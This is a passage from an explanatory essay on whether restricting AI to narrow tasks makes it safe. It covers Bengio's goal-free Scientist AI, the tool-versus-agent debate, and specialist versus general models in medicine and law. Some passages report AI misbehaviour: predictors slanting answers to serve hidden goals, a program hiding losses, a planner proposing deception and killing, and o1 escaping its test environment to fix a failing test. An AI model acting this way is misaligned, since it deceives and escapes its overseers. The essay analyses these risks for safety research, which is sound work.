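Of the four kinds of restriction, this proposal mostly relies on limits to task and authority, since the system may only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its knowledge could be unlimited. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, describes understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" that is separate from any preference about what happens. The proposal also requires that the system have no goals.

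The Scientist AI design has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. If someone wrote "this drug is safe", the system would treat the fact that they wrote it as evidence to explain, and estimate separately whether the drug is safe. An ordinary language model instead learns to continue text as people would, including people who are lying or mistaken.

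It would also average the predictions of competing theories instead of choosing one theory. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well. Under one, releasing a new chemical has a 40% chance of causing serious harm, and under the other it has a 0.1% chance. A system that settled on the second theory would report 0.1%. Averaging gives about 20%, so a safety check that rejects any action with a risk above 1% would stop the release.

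The result depends on how plausible each theory was to begin with. Bengio and colleagues follow the usual practice of giving shorter theories more weight, with the weight falling exponentially with length. If the weight halves with each extra bit (a single 0 or 1) needed to write a theory down, a theory that predicts harm and is ten bits longer than the other starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The average is then about 0.14%, and the same check would allow the release. More data could correct this, but the data might come from the first release itself.

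Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to help human scientists and to act as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another AI's planned actions and blocks the dangerous ones. They acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

### Whether goals can stay out

Many people doubt that a powerful predictor would remain free of goals. Training might produce one that answered accurately nearly all the time but slanted a few important answers to bring about some result. Before Karnofsky's essay, Yudkowsky had made the related argument that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think.

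*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers must never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. They train it on a fixed set of data and judge it only by how well it explains that data. A company that released two versions and kept the one that led to more sales would break this rule. The developer would be the first to check compliance, but an outside auditor with access to the training records could check it too. Checking the training process is easier than searching a finished network for hidden goals.

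Following the rule removes an incentive to influence the world, but a dangerous predictor could still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and prove, under stated assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C limits how much training can increase that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share at most a thousandfold, the probability would be no more than one in a million.

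Nobody has measured either number for a real system. The case for a tiny R is that a serious plot would require many false judgements that fit together. If a plot needed the safety check to miss 30 separate warnings, and a random predictor missed each with an independent probability of 10%, the chance of missing all 30 would be 10⁻³⁰. But errors can share a cause, and if one predictor in a thousand had a single flaw that made it miss all 30, R would be at least one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that such coordinated patterns are rare, even if they come from a goal-seeking process inside the network. They also expect such a process to show up in the system's written explanations or make its predictions noticeably worse. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so the explanations could be incomplete.

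The proof is also not meant to cover several dangers, including honest mistakes due to missing data, deliberate misuse, trick questions, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. The step that separates facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements. LawZero is still developing the system and announced in July that donated computing would help it train and evaluate the core components (LawZero, 2026, *LawZero advances safe-by-design AI with support from NVIDIA*).

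The record of expert systems is only partly relevant to this proposal. Evidence that narrow knowledge makes a program brittle, if anything, favours Scientist AI, because a system with broad medical knowledge should avoid MYCIN's mistake about cholera. But MYCIN's advice could have killed a patient even though MYCIN had no goals and no power to act. A predictor without goals therefore needs testing for ordinary errors as much as MYCIN did, and its users need some way to notice those errors.

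Scientist AI could be overconfident too. Its theories can be of any length, so it would not be limited to a fixed list of answers as the Leeds program was, but it would have to find the right theory with limited computing. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the best conclusions that the data and starting assumptions support. A predictor that matches those conclusions perfectly will still miss any hazard they leave out.

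## Whether narrow AI can compete, and whether it is harmless

Proposals for bounded AI depend on people continuing to use bounded systems when less restricted ones are available, or accepting laws that require it. They also depend on bounded systems being able to do only limited harm. XCON's domain grew because Digital kept finding more work for a useful program, which gives some reason to doubt that a limit will last once it puts the system's owner at a disadvantage.

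### Why tools might become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, is the best-known case that tool AIs won't last. Part of the argument is economic. People rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver who asks for a route wants to arrive, and might prefer not to drive at all.

Having a person approve every decision also wastes much of a good program's speed, and the faster the program, the more of its speed is wasted. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to assess an insurance claim and an employee takes ten more to approve it. A firm that drops the approval handles each claim twice as fast. If the program improves and needs only one minute, dropping the approval cuts the total from 11 minutes to one.

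The person may also make the results worse. Gwern describes chess contests in which people could consult programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other part of the argument is that agents learn better. Suppose a compound breaks down at some temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees, and a chemist wants to find it to the nearest degree. Someone who fixes all the measurements in advance needs 1,023 of them, one at each degree in between. A program that chooses each measurement after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and finish in ten. Similarly, AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself, after first learning to predict the moves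 in human games.

Gwern connects this to brittleness. Programs that learned Go only from human games could respond badly to some very poor strategies, because no competent player had ever used them. A tool trained on routine cases can therefore be "very unsafe because it is dumb" in unusual cases, which an agent may have met while exploring. This is a serious objection to tools that learn only from records of experts at work, since the experts will have avoided the worst situations.

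*Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool might recommend that it be made an agent. If a hospital asks its planning program how best to shorten waiting lists, and that program is also the hospital's most capable scheduler, the best plan may be to let the program run the schedule.

### How far the argument goes

Many of the actions on Gwern's list give a system no power over anyone, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem and which examples to train on. A developer can also let a program explore in a simulator, stop its training, and then sell it as a program that only gives advice. So the learning argument is stronger against restricting how developers train a system than against restricting what it may do afterwards.

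Early language models are also some evidence against it, since they got nearly all their ability from predicting a fixed body of text. But they give the other side little support either. Gwern notes that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents quite well.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of the economic argument. They expect that a person who has to approve every action will either start approving without really checking or lose out to a less safe competitor. But they point to many arrangements between this and no oversight, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a system access only to what its job requires.

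The insurance firm could let its program pay small claims on its own and send the largest tenth of claims to an employee for approval. The average claim would then take two minutes, compared with one minute if the program paid every claim and 11 if an employee approved every claim. The firm would get most of the speed, and a person would still check the claims where a mistake costs the most. It would still need a way to notice if the program got thousands of small claims wrong.

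Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that poor safety is bad for business. Of the four self-driving companies they compared, Waymo had the best safety record and did best commercially, while Cruise was heading for closure and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think the companies' safety records affected their commercial results. That is probably true of Cruise, but mainly because California could take away its permit. Without a regulator with that power, competition might have rewarded the less cautious company.

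Eric Drexler expected specialised systems to do well for a different reason. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he describes a division of labour in which many services do bounded jobs. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the report under the same title, expected bounded services to arrive first, but a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. In computer vision and language, single systems trained on a whole task had repeatedly beaten systems assembled from parts.

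Shah has proved partly right. The same language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and companies now make specialised products by adapting it. Researchers can test whether the adapted product performs better than the original.

### Medicine

Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, an AI product for physicians. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes one of them, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another medical product, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The general models did better on 500 benchmark questions and on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians.

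Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse with somewhat newer general models. They collected 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty compared answers from two of the four systems, without knowing which two, and said which was better. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each system won minus the percentage it lost.

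| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence's largest lead in accuracy was over GPT-5.5. Physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer in 45% of those comparisons and GPT-5.5's in 15%, and rated the other 40% about equal.

The choice of questions may partly explain why the studies disagree. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU group took its real questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. So in each study, the winner was the kind of product the questions had come from. Physicians may well send different questions to different tools, in which case both results could be right for their own setting. OpenEvidence also won on questions from an independent benchmark, though by a smaller margin (14 points for accuracy).

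Both studies have other weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. The NYU group used three AI models to mark its 500 benchmark answers. When Feng and colleagues tried AI models as judges, GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so much that its rankings tended to be the reverse of the physicians'. The NYU group's results on 100 real questions are better evidence because physicians marked those answers.

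Neither result measures safety, because a physician can prefer one of two answers even when both recommend a dangerous dose. To set a minimum requirement of Rushby's kind, researchers would have to count the dangerous answers from each product.

Specialising a model can make it better at medicine and still leave it behind a stronger general model. *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical training improved models on most of its datasets, while *BRIDGE* (2025) found that specialised medical models were no better than general ones. The findings probably differ mainly because the studies made different comparisons. *Medmarks* compared each medical model with the general model it came from. *BRIDGE* ranked 95 models of all kinds together, and the medical model with the best average across specialties came 14th.

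Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at an American research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases. This is roughly what Lenat and Feigenbaum would have predicted. A specialised system is good at the usual questions, but general knowledge is more useful when a patient's case is unusual.

### Law

In legal work, the lead has switched between specialized and general models at least twice. In 2024 Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, reported that its own models produced 74% of an expert-quality piece of work on its benchmark and beat the leading general models. A year later, Harvey (2025) found that seven general models, once built into its software, did better than its original system, and it began offering customers models from Google and Anthropic. By early 2026, general models had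 risen from 60% to 90% on the benchmark, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026).

The company then went back to specialising. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes further training of GLM-5.1, a general open-weight model, on legal work. On a newer and harder benchmark, the resulting model met 91.3% of the marking criteria, more than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 did. It met every criterion on only 12.6% of the tasks, so a lawyer would still have to check nearly every document. The second figure is so much lower because each task has many criteria. If a task had 23, and the model met each with an independent probability of 0.913, it would meet all of them about 12% of the time (0.913²³ ≈ 0.12).

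These are a vendor's results on its own tests, but they are more believable because they go partly against its interest. They suggest that a specialist model's lead lasts until the next few general models come out, unless the company keeps retraining on newer general models. Harvey has since done that with Kimi K3.

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an outside comparison, tested ChatGPT and three specialist products on about 200 legal research questions in July 2025. ChatGPT was 80% accurate, as were the specialist products on average. The specialist products scored six points higher for citing good sources, which they could draw from their own databases. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so those that remained may have had better products than most.

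Fourteen of the questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these were 14 points lower on average, and only ChatGPT's did not drop. Fourteen questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but one would expect a narrow product to have trouble with questions of this kind.

### Where narrow training still leads, and what people are buying

The strongest narrow AI systems work on data very unlike ordinary text. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and AI weather models calculate the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running such a model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. Training on more novels and case law would not obviously improve predictions of protein shape or weather. Keep The Future Human similarly notes that many of the best systems for speech,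 images and games have been much narrower than a language model.

However, the success of a narrow system doesn't prevent people from using general systems in the same field. A language model that can run software can send a protein sequence to AlphaFold and use the predicted structure, so its user gets AlphaFold's predictions without giving up a general system.

OpenEvidence and the legal products built on GLM-5.1 and Kimi K3 are specialists in a different sense, because their makers have narrowed the task, the sources or the style of answer and have probably left most of the general knowledge in place. Spichak describes OpenEvidence as a language model trained on medical literature, and the legal products are general models with extra training. They show that products restricted to a narrow task can sell, but not that a system that knows only medicine or only law could compete.

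People want tools that only advise. American physicians ask OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day. People also want systems that act, such as Waymo's cars, and AI companies are building them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the leading laboratories make their models more agent-like because it makes business sense. Harvey describes its field as moving from chat to agents and workflows.

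Errors do slow this down. Harvey describes a three-step job in which a model completes 80% of the work at each step, so only about half is done at the end (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). At that rate, a firm has good reason to put a person between the steps. If the model completed 99% at each step, about 97% would be done at the end, and many firms would take the person out.

### Misuse

A narrow system can be misused in fewer ways than a general one, but those misuses can still be very harmful. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at a small American drug company modified a medicine-design program that could do nothing except design molecules. They changed it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them.

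Protein design tools raise the same problem. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that such tools could redesign known toxins on a computer so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often failed to recognise them. The team worked with the software's developers to fix this before publishing, but the improved software still missed about 3% of the versions the team judged most likely to work. The suppliers' screening and the difficulty of the laboratory work are the public's main protection here. Making the design tool narrower would add little, because its domain includes both harmful and useful proteins.

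Software security is similar. In August 2025, DARPA, an American defence research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in code. The systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and 18 that nobody had planted. Someone who learns of a flaw can repair it or exploit it. A company could sell a system that outputs only repairs, but a correct repair also shows where the flaw was. The contest systems relied on general language models. When Moonshot removed security material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, the model kept most of its hacking skill, so much of that skill probably comes with ordinary programming ability.

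Leaving the decision to a person was the main safeguard for MYCIN, but it does not protect against misuse, where the person intends the harm. Limiting a system's knowledge helps prevent misuse if the dangerous subject is left out. Otherwise, protection depends on who can get the system. Keep The Future Human compares a powerful tool to a chainsaw, which is not safe, but is not inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is. It proposes strict limits on which powerful tools developers may release to the public, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they download.

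### Errors repeated at scale

A narrow system can also do great damage by making one mistake very quickly, or in very many places. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its servers but missed one, which began running a disused function. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The system never left its domain, which was sending orders to stock exchanges. Gwern attributes the case to speed, since a trading firm that kept many people in the loop could not have made a profit.

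Medical software can repeat an error at every hospital that installs it, while a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure of Epic's sepsis model partly to an input that recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Like an order for a blood culture, a prescription shows that the doctor already suspects an infection.

A tool can cause harm even if all its answers are correct. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes.

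The city then builds a short link, which takes no time to cross, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. A navigation program calculates that using both narrow roads is quickest for each driver, whatever the others do. When all 4,000 follow its advice, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80, which is 15 minutes longer than before the link was built. Anyone who switched back to an old route would need 85. The program's task is to find the best route for one driver, so the effect on other drivers is outside its domain.

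Narrowness helps with errors of this kind because it makes a system easier to test and limits easier to write. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators tightened the rules that halt trading when prices move too far. These halts can be automatic because prices are numbers. But the size of the damage depends mostly on how many people use the system, how fast it acts and whether anyone can undo what it did, and a narrow system can be dangerous in all three respects.

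### Systems with their own ends

Of the ways a narrow system could cause harm, pursuing goals its developers didn't intend is the least likely. Drexler's reasoning, as Shah summarizes it, is that a service has limited time, so it gains nothing from planning to acquire money or computers for later. Training for one task also tends to weed out thinking that doesn't help with it, just as engineers leave bus seats out of a racing car.

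Shah notes an exception for anything that helps before the time runs out. A trading program whose owner judges it at the end of each day has no use for a ten-year plan, but it could still gain by hiding a loss until the market closes.

In the discussion below the summary, the researcher Wei Dai raised a harder case, a bounded service that writes long-term plans. If asked for a way to cure cancer, it might produce a plan that involves killing people and deceiving anyone who could stop it. Shah replied that the dangerous aims would be in the plan and not in the service, and that this seemed easier to deal with, though he admitted he couldn't really say why. One possible reason is that people can read a plan before carrying it out. Dai worried that someone might skip that step to save time. A planner for aircraft loads doesn't have this problem, because its plans contain only cargo positions.

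Restricting an AI to a narrow domain therefore protects best when its knowledge is narrow as well as its task. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites an older OpenAI model, o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Its assignment was narrow, but it had enough knowledge of computers to get around the obstacle. A legal or medical product built on a general model similarly combines a narrow task with broad knowledge.

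AlphaFold has no goals and lacks the knowledge to pursue any, so nobody worries that it will scheme. But a general agent that uses AlphaFold as a tool has its own goals, and AlphaFold's narrowness doesn't limit them.
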